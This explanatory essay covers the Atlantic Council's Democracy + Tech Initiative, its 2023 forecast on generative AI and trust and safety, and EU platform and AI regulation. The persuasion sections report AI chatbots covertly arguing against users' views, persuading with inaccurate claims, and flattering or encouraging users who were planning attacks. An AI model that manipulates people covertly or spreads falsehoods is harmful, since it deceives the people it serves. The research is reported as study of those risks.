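# The Atlantic Council's Democracy + Tech Initiative and its work on AI governance

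## What the Initiative is and the argument it began with

The Democracy + Tech Initiative is a policy group at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Its staff and fellows study how companies and governments fund, build and govern digital technology, and they argue that human rights and democratic accountability should determine how this is done. They worked on social media before AI. The Initiative grew out of the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a team at the Council that investigates influence operations using publicly available material.

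Rogers and Kempe (2026), in *The Atlantic Council at 65, the US at 250*, trace the Council to a July 1961 meeting that US Secretary of State Dean Rusk called for groups working on ties between the United States and Europe. DFRLab started in 2016 and has since run more than 1,000 investigations, by the Council's count. The Initiative works on what platforms and governments should do about an influence campaign once it has been exposed.

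The public launch came on 17 June 2021. (A biography page, DFRLab's *Graham Brookie*, has 2019 instead, perhaps because the work began before the announcement.) Rose Jackson, the first director, gave the reasons in DFRLab's *Atlantic Council’s Digital Forensic Research Lab Launches Democracy + Tech Initiative* (2021). She called the moment the greatest challenge to universal rights since the Cold War and wanted to connect policy communities that rarely spoke to each other. The announcement set out five aims:

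- put human rights and democracy at the centre of technology debates;
- look past the controversies of the day;
- give people around the world a stake in decisions about global technology;
- connect government, industry and civil society;
- bring forward a new generation of leaders.

This is a rather thin programme, since most of it concerns who takes part in the debate, with very little on what the rules should be. The Initiative repeatedly uses the phrase "rights-respecting", by which it means judging a technology, and any law that regulates it, by the effect on human rights such as expression and privacy.

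In May 2024 the Atlantic Council (2024) grouped its technology work into five programmes: DFRLab, the Initiative, the GeoTech Center, the Cyber Statecraft Initiative and a Capacity Building Initiative for training. The GeoTech Center covers emerging technologies, including AI, and the Cyber Statecraft Initiative covers security and conflict in cyberspace. An Atlantic Council page with entries up to November 2026 still lists all five. This structure puts the Initiative on the same level as DFRLab, although DFRLab still describes the Initiative as its own policy practice.

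The Atlantic Council's GeoTech Commission on AI and its Transatlantic Digital Marketplace Initiative are separate from the Democracy + Tech Initiative, though readers can easily confuse their work. According to the Council's annual report (Atlantic Council, 2026), the commission's main goal is American leadership in AI alongside allies, while the marketplace initiative, part of the Europe Center, publishes on the EU's efforts to build its own technology.

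### The people

Before becoming director, Jackson had been chief of staff of the State Department's human rights bureau and had founded Beacon, a company whose platform helped people take civic and political action. The Council's web pages conflict about whether she is still director. Atlantic Council's *Democracy + Tech Initiative* and a DFRLab biography list her as director, but Atlantic Council's *Rose Jackson* lists her as former director. The last page is more reliable because it places her within the Technology Programs, which did not exist before May 2024. She was still director in June 2024, when DFRLab published her remarks to a UN telecommunications forum, so she left the post later.

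The Initiative's page lists no successor, and only Graham Brookie appears under "leadership". Brookie joined the Council in 2017 after posts at the White House and the National Security Council. He is now the Council's vice president for technology programs and strategy and DFRLab's senior director, so he oversees four other programmes besides the Initiative.

Konstantinos Komaitis is a Geneva-based resident senior fellow with the Initiative. According to DFRLab's *Konstantinos Komaitis*, he leads the Council's work on global digital governance and democracy. He previously handled data governance at *The New York Times*, was a senior director at the Internet Society, and taught internet policy at the University of Strathclyde. Mark Scott writes mainly on European digital rules and Kenton Thibaut mainly on China. The Initiative has published work by both, and both were still publishing through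 DFRLab's page at the Council in September 2026, though bylines there don't include job titles.

### Whose view, and whose money

Under the Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy*, the Council takes no positions as an organisation, and its publications state the views of their authors. An article by Komaitis is therefore evidence of what Komaitis thinks. The Initiative seldom has a single position on an AI question, and two fellows can contradict each other without either misrepresenting it.

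This point has limits, though. The Initiative recruits fellows who share its mission, which accounts for some of their agreement. The Council's president, Frederick Kempe, also wrote in a February 2025 Council newsletter that the organisation is nonpartisan but not neutral, and has never been shy about advocating for US interests.

The Atlantic Council's funding raises a sharper worry, because an institution that houses a programme on democratic accountability takes money from a monarchy and from companies whose regulation that programme discusses. The Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists the US State and Defense Departments, the embassy of the United Arab Emirates and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving among those who gave $1 million or more. Amazon Web Services gave between $500,000 and $999,999, Google between $250,000 and $499,999, and Meta and Microsoft between $100,000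 and $249,999 each. Two years earlier, the *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) had listed Meta in the top band. These figures cover the whole Council and don't show what any donor contributes to DFRLab or the Initiative.

The Council replies that every donor must accept its independent control over the content and conclusions of sponsored work, and that it discloses its funding each year. The independence rule safeguards reports against rewriting by donors, but it does less to protect the choice of subjects, because work that no donor wants to pay for may never start. The disclosure is also incomplete, since five anonymous donors in the bands between $250,000 and $999,999 gave a total of at least $1.75 million in 2025.

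On 20 January 2025 President Trump paused US foreign assistance for ninety days, and the Council received stop-work orders. Kempe wrote that it had suspended projects on China and Iran and halted several programmes meant to advance American technological leadership abroad. He said federal funds were a relatively small part of the Council's income, but argued that a permanent cut would mainly benefit China, Iran and Russia. He did not name DFRLab or the Initiative, so the damage to either is hard to judge, though both evidently survived. The State and Defense Departments were still among the Council's largest donors in 2025, and the technology programmes together ran 55 training courses that year for more than 1,200 people.

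### Jackson's testimony of December 2021

The launch announcement stated aims but gave little argument for them. Jackson made the argument six months later, on 9 December 2021, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee hearing on algorithms and "persuasive technology". *Written Testimony of Rose Jackson* (Jackson, 2021) begins with the business model of the large platforms and treats harmful content as one of its products.

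She argues, roughly, that platforms depend on targeted advertising for revenue. Digital advertising was worth about $356 billion in 2020. Targeting needs personal data, and services collect more of it the longer a person stays. Companies therefore tune their recommendation systems to hold attention, and outrage holds attention well. Data brokers package what the companies collect and sell it to almost any buyer, including foreign intelligence services. If this is right, the loss of privacy, the amplification of harmful content and the decay of public information have a common source, and a law aimed at just one of them will fall short.

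Privacy legislation comes first on her list because it would change the incentive at the start of the chain. She wanted a federal law giving every American control over what data companies collect, how they use it and who has access, a point she shortened under questioning to "privacy, privacy, privacy". She pointed out that American companies already comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and with strong state laws in California and Illinois, and she wanted Congress to extend those protections to all Americans.

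Another witness, Dean Eckles, gave reasons for caution in testimony published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023). Eckles, a marketing professor at MIT who had worked as a scientist at Facebook, described a leaked company experiment that compared Facebook's ranked feed with a reverse chronological one. The chronological feed made more money, though it brought other harms. The higher revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that advertising income explains why platforms rank content as they do. This is only one experiment, and a company might give up some revenue now to keep its users for longer, but Jackson's argument needs more support on this point than she gave it.

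Eckles also cited evidence that the GDPR had increased market concentration, because many firms stopped dealing with all but the largest companies, which could guarantee compliance. Jackson had argued that the existing patchwork of laws already favours the largest companies. Both can be true, so the effect of a single federal law on competition would depend on whether it was clear enough for small firms to follow cheaply. Eckles blamed much of the GDPR's trouble on its ambiguity.

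The rest of her programme concerns how the government organises its work on technology. Separate committees of Congress were handling privacy, competition, security and foreign influence, often for the same few companies, and the executive branch was similarly divided. She asked for one White House official with a mandate across national security, economic, domestic and science policy, for a place for technology in high-level diplomacy, and for a new bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, the industry's main regulator, had about 1,100 employees, down from 1,746 in 1979.

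She tied all this to foreign policy, arguing that American companies follow whatever rules other countries write, so a United States without its own rules lets others decide what Americans may do online. She added that divisions among democracies help China and Russia promote a state-controlled internet, and she called the lack of regulation at home a national security threat. This was perhaps a shrewd way to address senators, and it also shows that the Initiative's case for universal rights was closely tied from the start to a case for American leadership.

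Her survey of laws in other democracies shows what she means by "rights-respecting". She wrote that governments have a duty to protect rights and companies a responsibility to respect them, a division familiar from the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. She praised the EU's draft Digital Services Act, which would let users see why a platform recommends something and opt out of recommendations based on personal data. But she criticised bills in Britain and Canada that would make companies search for vaguely defined "harmful" speech, and an Australian law under which an official can order removals with no recourse for the company or the user. She criticised India most harshly, for making local employees criminally liable if their companies refuse a takedown request. Her standard is that a law should give people control, explanations and a way to appeal, without giving officials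 loosely defined powers over speech.

She applied the same reasoning to transparency, which almost everyone in the debate supported. "Transparency is a means, not an end," she wrote, and few people could say exactly what they wanted disclosed. If a platform explains why its algorithm shows someone a post but doesn't let them change or switch off the algorithm, they have learned something but gained no power. She also warned that researchers drift towards whatever data is available, with experts talking constantly about Facebook partly because they knew more about it than about YouTube or Reddit. DFRLab's press release from the next day, *Democracy + Tech Initiative Director Rose Jackson Testifies to Senate* (2021), more bluntly called transparency a red herring unless a fair process and accountability come with it.

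Disclosure can also backfire. Eckles described a case from his own research in which political groups in India coordinated on WhatsApp to push their topics up Twitter's trending list. They succeeded partly because the ranking was so simple and open. He suggested that platforms disclose the weights they give to different goals, such as clicks or users' answers to surveys. His proposal fits Jackson's demand for disclosure with a purpose better than publishing everything would.

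Jackson gave her warning against treating algorithms as infallible in an answer to Senator Amy Klobuchar. She said people who overrate these systems may let them decide insurance premiums or criminal sentences. She imagined someone who joins a bar's loyalty scheme and loses an Apple Watch. Each record is accurate, but together they suggest more drinking and less exercise, so an algorithm wrongly infers that the person is a depressed alcoholic, and a lender refuses them a loan.

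Jackson said that nothing made this illegal, which may be too strong. At the same hearing, Senator Brian Schatz asked about existing powers under the fair-lending and credit-reporting laws. Jessica González of the advocacy group Free Press Action answered that the FTC should enforce the credit-reporting law, though the two statutes might not be broad enough. Jackson's underlying point still holds, and it also applies to some of Jackson's own allies, because critics who describe algorithms as all-powerful manipulators encourage the same belief in their accuracy. This part of the testimony applies more directly than any other to AI systems that make or inform decisions about people.

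### The Election Integrity Partnership

Jackson also told the senators about the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked misleading claims about voting during the 2020 US election and later brought DFRLab its most serious criticism. Tech Policy Press' *Graham Brookie* lists DFRLab among the project's founding partners. Jackson said DFRLab worked with Stanford and the University of Washington, and closely with the Department of Homeland Security, its cybersecurity agency CISA and the platforms. She described the task as narrow, a response to Russian interference in 2016, and its success as "decent". The main lesson she drew was that platforms had very different moderation rules and standards for explaining them.

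Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee later accused the partnership of helping the federal government suppress Americans' lawful speech. Its organisers replied that it was independent research, that the government did not direct it, and that platforms decided for themselves what to do about the posts it reported. James Poulos of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, had made a broader version of this complaint at the 2021 hearing, warning that some outside researchers wanted to steer social media towards a kind of predictive policing, in which platforms keep people away from opinions that might one day lead to extremism.

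Neither side disputes that researchers, officials and companies were in close contact, which Jackson volunteered, but they disagree about what the contact amounted to. The strongest point in the partnership's favour is that platforms are free to ignore a researcher's report. Still, Jackson had faulted Australia for removals without recourse, and a user whose post disappears after a researcher reports it may never learn who reported it or how to respond. By the Initiative's own standard, such a partnership should tell the public clearly what it reports, to whom, and with what result.

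## The 2023 task force and its forecast of generative AI

The Election Integrity Partnership dealt with one kind of abuse around one election. In 2023, a larger project examined how online services handle abuse in general and tried to predict how generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code) would affect that work.

DFRLab began assembling the Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web in December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kat Duffy directed it, and Jackson sat on its steering committee. Its forty members came from companies such as Discord, Roblox and OpenAI, and from universities, civil society groups and foundations. They held interviews, roundtables and briefings over the five months to May 2023, with help from fifteen outside organisations and dozens of other experts. In June, DFRLab published the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023),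 an executive report with six annexes.

The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The staff then merged the contributions into a text that they say does not represent any individual member's opinion. Anonymity probably made the meetings franker, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing where forty people with such different employers disagreed.

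### What the task force concluded

Trust and safety is the work of preventing and handling abuse on an online service, including writing its rules, moderating content and hearing appeals. Trust and safety staff deal with the harm people do by using the service, such as defrauding pensioners through an ordinary account, whereas cybersecurity staff deal with outsiders who attack it, for example by breaking in to steal passwords. The task force admitted that no single definition satisfies everyone, and that American companies had built the field largely around American values.

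The Atlantic Council's executive report has eight findings. Trust and safety was changing from a closed group of specialists inside large companies into a profession, which made it easier for outsiders to work with them. Academics, journalists and civil society groups had expertise that companies needed. Moderators who look at traumatic material all day and researchers who face harassment for what they publish needed protection. The field could save time by borrowing from older ones, chiefly cybersecurity and human rights law, and from the games industry, which had long experience with live voice chat and children as users. Known harms would also occur on new technologies, and new harms would appear there.

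The task force's argument depends mostly on the other two findings. Platforms don't bear all of the harm that happens on them, so they spend less on preventing it than would be best for society. Executives also tend to see trust and safety as a cost, partly because there is no agreed way to measure how well a team does it. Regulation would change this somewhat, though the task force feared that companies would do only what the law required. It concluded that philanthropies and governments could change the incentives and fill the gaps.

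It made five recommendations:

- correct market failures, for instance by paying for studies of what trust and safety teams are worth to a business;
- build up the profession, with university courses, certificates and better protection for moderators;
- share knowledge across companies, perhaps through a joint centre for reports of threats that starts with elections;
- give civil society groups flexible funding and protection from attack, particularly outside the United States and Europe;
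- invest in research on coming technologies, and in a nonprofit that would supply smaller platforms with free or cheap moderation tools.

The task force aimed this advice mainly at philanthropies because it thought companies would prove unable or unwilling to solve the core problems, and governments had always acted too slowly, except when they wanted to censor or spy on people. Foundations can quickly fund work that no company has a reason to pay for. Many other groups were already writing principles and standards, so the task force looked for projects that could start as soon as they had funding.

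The task force's conclusion that foundations should fund trust and safety is somewhat awkward, given who paid for the task force and who sat on it. Its funders were two foundations, Schmidt Futures and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Eli Sugarman, a fellow at Schmidt Futures, sat on the steering committee and contributed to Annex 6. Many members were trust and safety professionals, and some came from ActiveFence and Spectrum Labs, which sell trust and safety services. The conclusion may well be right, since the argument about market failure doesn't depend on who makes it, but it needs more support than the members' agreement.

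### The forecast in Annex 6

The forecast takes up about two pages of Annex 6, the Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023). Its contributors included Dave Willner, then head of trust and safety at OpenAI, and Yoel Roth of the University of California, Berkeley.

The contributors first warned that generative AI reduces the money, time and skill needed to produce realistic harmful content in bulk, and makes that content more convincing and harder to tell from the real thing. Moderators would therefore face more fakes and better ones. Earlier influence campaigns had relied on text and images because these were easy to make. The contributors said nobody had yet seen what a targeted campaign with cheap video and voice might look like, and they worried because people are less used to doubting video than text.

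They thought the same technology could help moderators in three ways. In "data curation", a model finds harmful or fake content and sends the right cases to human reviewers, who then see less of the worst material. During training, developers can build in guardrails with techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the answers those people prefer. After deployment, a model can evaluate content already in circulation, and browser extensions can put warning labels on probable fakes.

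The most specific prediction is about classifiers, the programs that sort posts into categories such as spam or hate speech. Classifiers usually learn from labelled examples, which are scarce in minority languages. A generative model could write and label examples in such a language and train a classifier on them within hours, a job that used to take weeks or months.

The contributors expected AI to handle stable tasks well and changing social contexts badly. They wrote that models tend to flatter their users, have no internal model of what is true, and learn nothing after training ends. They expected that people would have to keep auditing the models. The contributors also relayed a warning that fake audio and video might defeat age checks that rely on a voice or a face. Several countries were considering making age checks compulsory at the time.

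### More abuse, unevenly spread

Some of the best evidence on these predictions comes from people who work in trust and safety. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) gathered 43 experts from 15 countries in five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. The workshops covered child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism, one topic each. Participants described their experiences with generative AI, discussed how attackers might use it, and wrote optimistic stories set two years in the future. Four of the five researchers work for Google, which hosted the workshops. The results are the opinions of a small, hand-picked but well-informed group.

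These experts largely confirmed the prediction about cost and volume. One child-safety specialist said that workloads sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stayed the same. A scams expert pointed out that one prompt can now produce disinformation in ten languages.

Generated child abuse images can also escape detection. Platforms find known abuse images by comparing their digital fingerprints, called hashes, against a shared list. This works when the same few hundred thousand images keep circulating, but a newly generated image has no hash on the list.

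Election specialists expected much less change from generative AI, perhaps only a modest effect, because they already faced more misinformation than anyone could moderate, often for political reasons. Their view matters for DFRLab's own work on influence campaigns. Annex 6 treats fraud, spam and propaganda as though AI would change them all in much the same way, which now looks wrong.

They also focused on fakes. The extremism experts described funny or attractive AI-made content that breaks no rules but leads viewers to extremist groups elsewhere. Better deepfake detection would do little about cartoons that nobody mistakes for real.

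### Persuasion in experiments

The contributors were right that AI would produce more convincing material, but they had in mind fake articles, pictures and recordings. They did not discuss conversation, which is the subject of the most striking results since then.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

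AI shifted opinion more than every group of people it was compared with. Its effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary members of the public, 5.6 points larger than that of the top performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers and 4.6 points larger than that of elite debaters. The 56 debaters had chosen the topics themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

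Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The AI wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

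If audiences can't filter out falsehoods, how developers and operators set up the model matters a lot. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theory, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote it. This is decent support for the guardrails in Annex 6 where the operator wants them, but a propagandist who runs an open model can leave them out.

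*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

The effects fade, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on giving.

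### From experiments to real campaigns

In most of these studies, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

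They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. That seems right for assistants that people choose to use. But the experiment covered a single policy, and its result may not apply to a network of fake accounts that starts arguments with strangers.

There is much less evidence about real influence operations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns that experimented openly with AI texting before the 2026 midterms, sometimes to persuade voters. Neither source shows how many people changed their minds. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, we should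 see it working by now, and we don't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the studies suggest.

The lack of visible results doesn't show that such operations fail, because a one-point shift in an election is hard to trace to any cause and covert operators try not to be seen. But the experiments measure what happens once a person is in the conversation, and a propagandist has to get people into it first. Annex 6 is well supported on how cheaply an operation can now produce its material. Its contributors didn't estimate how much opinion such an operation would shift, and a large effect remains unproven. Their worry about video also seems exaggerated, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages.

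### Help for moderators

Warning labels, one of the remedies in Annex 6, seem to offer weak protection against persuasion. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Political messages were just as persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the label.

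Labels may work better when they disclose a purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. Telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect on every issue, by an estimated two points or more, while a simple label did little. This fits Jackson's 2021 argument that transparency is useful only when people can use what they learn.

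The experts whom Kelley and colleagues brought together shared much of Annex 6's optimism about moderation, but they were mostly describing hopes. They expected AI to take over easy cases and spare moderators some of the worst material. They also saw drawbacks that the annex leaves out. Staff who test a model's safeguards have to think like an abuser and then look at what the model produces, which one participant found very hard. Another said that easy cases help train moderators, so a team that gives all such cases to AI may lose some of that training.

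The prediction about minority languages is also unproven. Experts on hate and harassment said that platforms often have no human moderators for a language, and they hoped AI could fill the gap. Synthetic examples may not meet this need, because a model that is weak in a language will produce poor examples, and a classifier trained on them will repeat the mistakes. Measuring how often this happens requires tests in particular languages, using posts that real people wrote.

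Part of the reasoning in Annex 6 about changing social contexts is weaker now, because a fixed training date matters less when a system can search the web, as the automated fact-checker in Hackenburg and colleagues' study did. Coded language is a harder problem. Some workshop participants thought AI would eventually handle it, and others thought people would always have to. One feared that executives would see cheap software removing the obvious hate speech and fire the human moderators without understanding what they were still doing.

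The contributors seem to have underestimated the importance of their remark about flattery. They listed flattery as a weakness in a moderator's tool, but an extremism expert at the workshops described chatbots that encouraged users who were planning attacks, simply because developers had built them to be supportive.

### A forecast without probabilities

Annex 6 is hard to score because it contains no probabilities or dates. For example, the contributors wrote that age-check tools based on audio or video "may be rendered obsolete", without saying when or how often a tool would have to fail to count as obsolete. If a third of teenagers could fool a face scan in 2027, the prediction could be judged either right or wrong. The executive report also forecasts that risk and harm will grow at an "exponential pace", but gives no figures to show what is growing or how fast. A good deal of the forecast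 describes, in the present tense, things that were already happening in mid-2023.

Elsewhere in the annex, the contributors praise a better model for forecasting, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which cybersecurity staff use to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a given software flaw within thirty days. They could have estimated something similar for generative AI, such as the probability that most influence campaigns a large platform removed in 2025 would use generated video.

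The task force had some reason to omit odds, since it wanted to guide grants and funders can often act without them. Better mental health care for moderators, for example, makes sense whether abuse doubles or grows tenfold. The executive report also turns parts of the forecast into research questions, including whether watermarks help people recognise AI content and whether AI can improve classifiers in smaller languages. But a foundation with limited money may have to choose between deepfake detection and language tools, and to do so it needs some idea of which problem will grow faster. Rough estimates from forty experts would have helped, and the differences between them would have shown disagreements that are not visible in the merged text.

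Annex 6 appears to be the Initiative's main piece of AI forecasting. The same report also discusses the future of virtual reality and decentralised social networks, again without odds or dates. DFRLab could still start to make the AI forecast testable by using its own investigations to count, each year, how many influence campaigns used generated video or voice and how many people each one reached.

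## Analysis of the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act

When the task force turned to foundations in 2023, the EU had already passed the Digital Services Act, which sets rules for how large platforms deal with abuse, and was negotiating the AI Act. Much of the Initiative's later work concerns these two laws, and Mark Scott is its main author on them.

### How the Digital Services Act works

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms of every size, but the heaviest duties apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the law against them, while national authorities deal with the rest. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) names Meta, Google, X, TikTok, Temu and the retailer Zalando among the companies affected. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox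 and ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine, so these duties now apply to the best-known generative AI product.

Each of these companies must look for "systemic risks" in the design and use of its service. The law lists the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, "civic discourse", public health, children and people's wellbeing. The company must reduce the risks it finds and pay an outside firm to audit its compliance. It must also give researchers access to its data and offer a version of its recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user, an option Jackson had praised in the draft law in 2021. Companies write their own risk assessments, so others can check them mainly through the audits and outside research.

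Before fining a company, the Commission normally opens an investigation and issues a preliminary finding, which the company can answer. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, though the company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments. The Commission issued its first final decision in December 2025, against X. It announced a preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026 (European Commission, 2026), and one against Meta followed on 3 December. Meta has also promised to make it easier for users to report illegal posts and contest moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). In November, *Disinfo Update* (2026), the newsletter of the research group EU DisinfoLab, described the Commission's DSA enforcement as understaffed.

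### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Uses such as sorting CVs, marking exams and scoring borrowers are "high-risk" and are legal if the system meets requirements such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The third level requires only transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and the Act sets no requirements for all other uses. The high-risk rules should protect people like the wrongly rejected borrower in Jackson's testimony.

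General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have had separate rules since August 2025. Their makers must document the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents. "Systemic risk" has a different meaning here and refers to dangers from a model's capabilities, such as help with building weapons. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026.

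The high-risk rules are running late, mainly because companies don't yet have the technical standards for complying with them. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports one finished standard. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models and points companies to a voluntary code of practice. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but following the code doesn't give that protection.

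In late 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify its rules on data and AI. The AI part is now law as EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was signed on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postpones the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. It keeps the existing bans and adds one, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It does not amend the EU's data protection law.

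Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only allow more time. The extra time will be useful if the standards bodies finish their work by late 2027. If they don't, the EU will face the same choice again, and in the meantime people denied a job or a loan because of a bad algorithm will lack the Act's protection.

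### Has compliance become a ceiling?

In 2023, the task force warned that companies might respond to laws of this kind by doing only what was required and dropping any work that went beyond it. It also warned that they might move staff and money from non-English-speaking markets to compliance. A team with a fixed budget will satisfy a regulator that can fine it before it serves users in a country without one.

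The first real evidence came from the DSA risk assessments and audits that companies published in late 2024. Regulators spent a year reviewing them and summarised them in a report. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reads that report as a mixture of useful evidence and political self-defence. Companies described terrorist content, child abuse material and violent attacks on women on almost all platforms, and a rise in covert foreign activity around elections. Online marketplaces reported counterfeit toys and unapproved medicines. Companies and civil society groups worried that recommendation systems promote harmful posts because these keep people engaged, a concern close to Jackson's 2021 argument. Companies also used AI to find illegal material, but couldn't always explain why it had removed a particular post.

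Scott's most important finding is that regulators still depended on companies to flag problems more than two years after the law took effect, and that companies mostly chose the remedies as well, such as new terms of service or age checks. The regulators accepted that future reports would need evidence from other sources, including the data that platforms must open to researchers.

None of this shows that compliance has become a ceiling on what companies do. A risk assessment describes what a company does now, but to test the warning we would need to know what it has stopped doing since the law took effect. Scott mentions that social media companies are pulling back from trust and safety, but they might have cut even more without the DSA.

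The warning about non-English markets is also untested, and Scott's analysis doesn't break the findings down by language. If the effect exists, I expect it to affect some non-English speakers more than others.

The EU has 24 official languages, so the Digital Services Act (DSA) may lead companies to spend more on moderation in Greek or Slovak and less in Burmese or Amharic. The DSA requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. It does not require the same figures for the rest of the world's languages, which would show whether companies are shifting resources in this way.

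The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, with billions of views in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. The Commission says the risk "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The finding is preliminary, and Meta has yet to reply. If the finding holds, Meta submitted its assessments every year while doing less than the law required. Still, the assessments gave the Commission a record to judge Meta against, so the annual requirement can be useful even when a company puts little effort into it.

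The political scientist Falkner argues that the DSA favours platforms over citizens, and Scott's reading of the assessments supports much of this. The companies describe the risks, choose most of the remedies and hire the auditors. Peers adds that the courts have not settled whether an individual can sue a platform for breaking the DSA. The law does give people an explanation and a way to complain when a platform removes their post, which is much of what Jackson asked for. It gives them far less say over how a platform ranks posts for everyone.

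### The charge of censorship

The Trump administration, by contrast, attacks the DSA as a law that censors speech and targets American companies. Scott (2026) reports in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* that Trump has accused Brussels of treating Silicon Valley as its piggybank.

There is a serious argument behind the charge. The law's instruction to platforms to reduce "negative effects on civic discourse" is vague, and the fine for doing too little can be enormous, so a cautious company will remove some lawful posts to be safe. If it finds a single set of rules cheaper to run, it will remove those posts everywhere, and Americans will lose speech that the US Constitution protects from their own government. McCarthy (2026) makes a similar argument about a related EU plan in *European Democracy Shield*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warning that the plan could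 export European speech rules through pressure on American platforms.

The Initiative should find this criticism harder to dismiss than most defenders of the DSA do, because Jackson's objection to the vague wording of the British and Canadian bills applies equally to "civic discourse". The best reply is that the DSA also counts damage to free expression as a systemic risk, so a platform that removes too much can break the law as well. The regulators' report makes this point repeatedly and stresses that the law doesn't determine whether individual posts stay up. Scott treats those passages as a tactical answer to Washington, which seems right, but they could also be true. In practice, the protection for free expression depends on whether companies fear a fine for removing too much as much as they fear one for removing too little.

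The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, has found that the records kept under the DSA cannot show the law's effect on speech. Platforms must give a reason when they remove a post, but the reason is usually a breach of their own rules, and nobody can tell from it whether they would have removed the post without the DSA. The records therefore can't prove either the administration's claim of censorship or the Commission's denial. A better test would compare how platforms treat similar posts inside and outside the EU, which would be a good use of the researcher access that the law promises.

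The claim about American companies is weaker. Peers points out that nearly half of the companies under the strictest rules are not American, and that the threshold is based on the number of users. A neutral threshold doesn't rule out selective enforcement, but the Commission has also pursued TikTok, and Scott notes that Meta's recent settlement in California mirrors the Commission's own findings against Meta and TikTok.

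### Health data and the advantage of size

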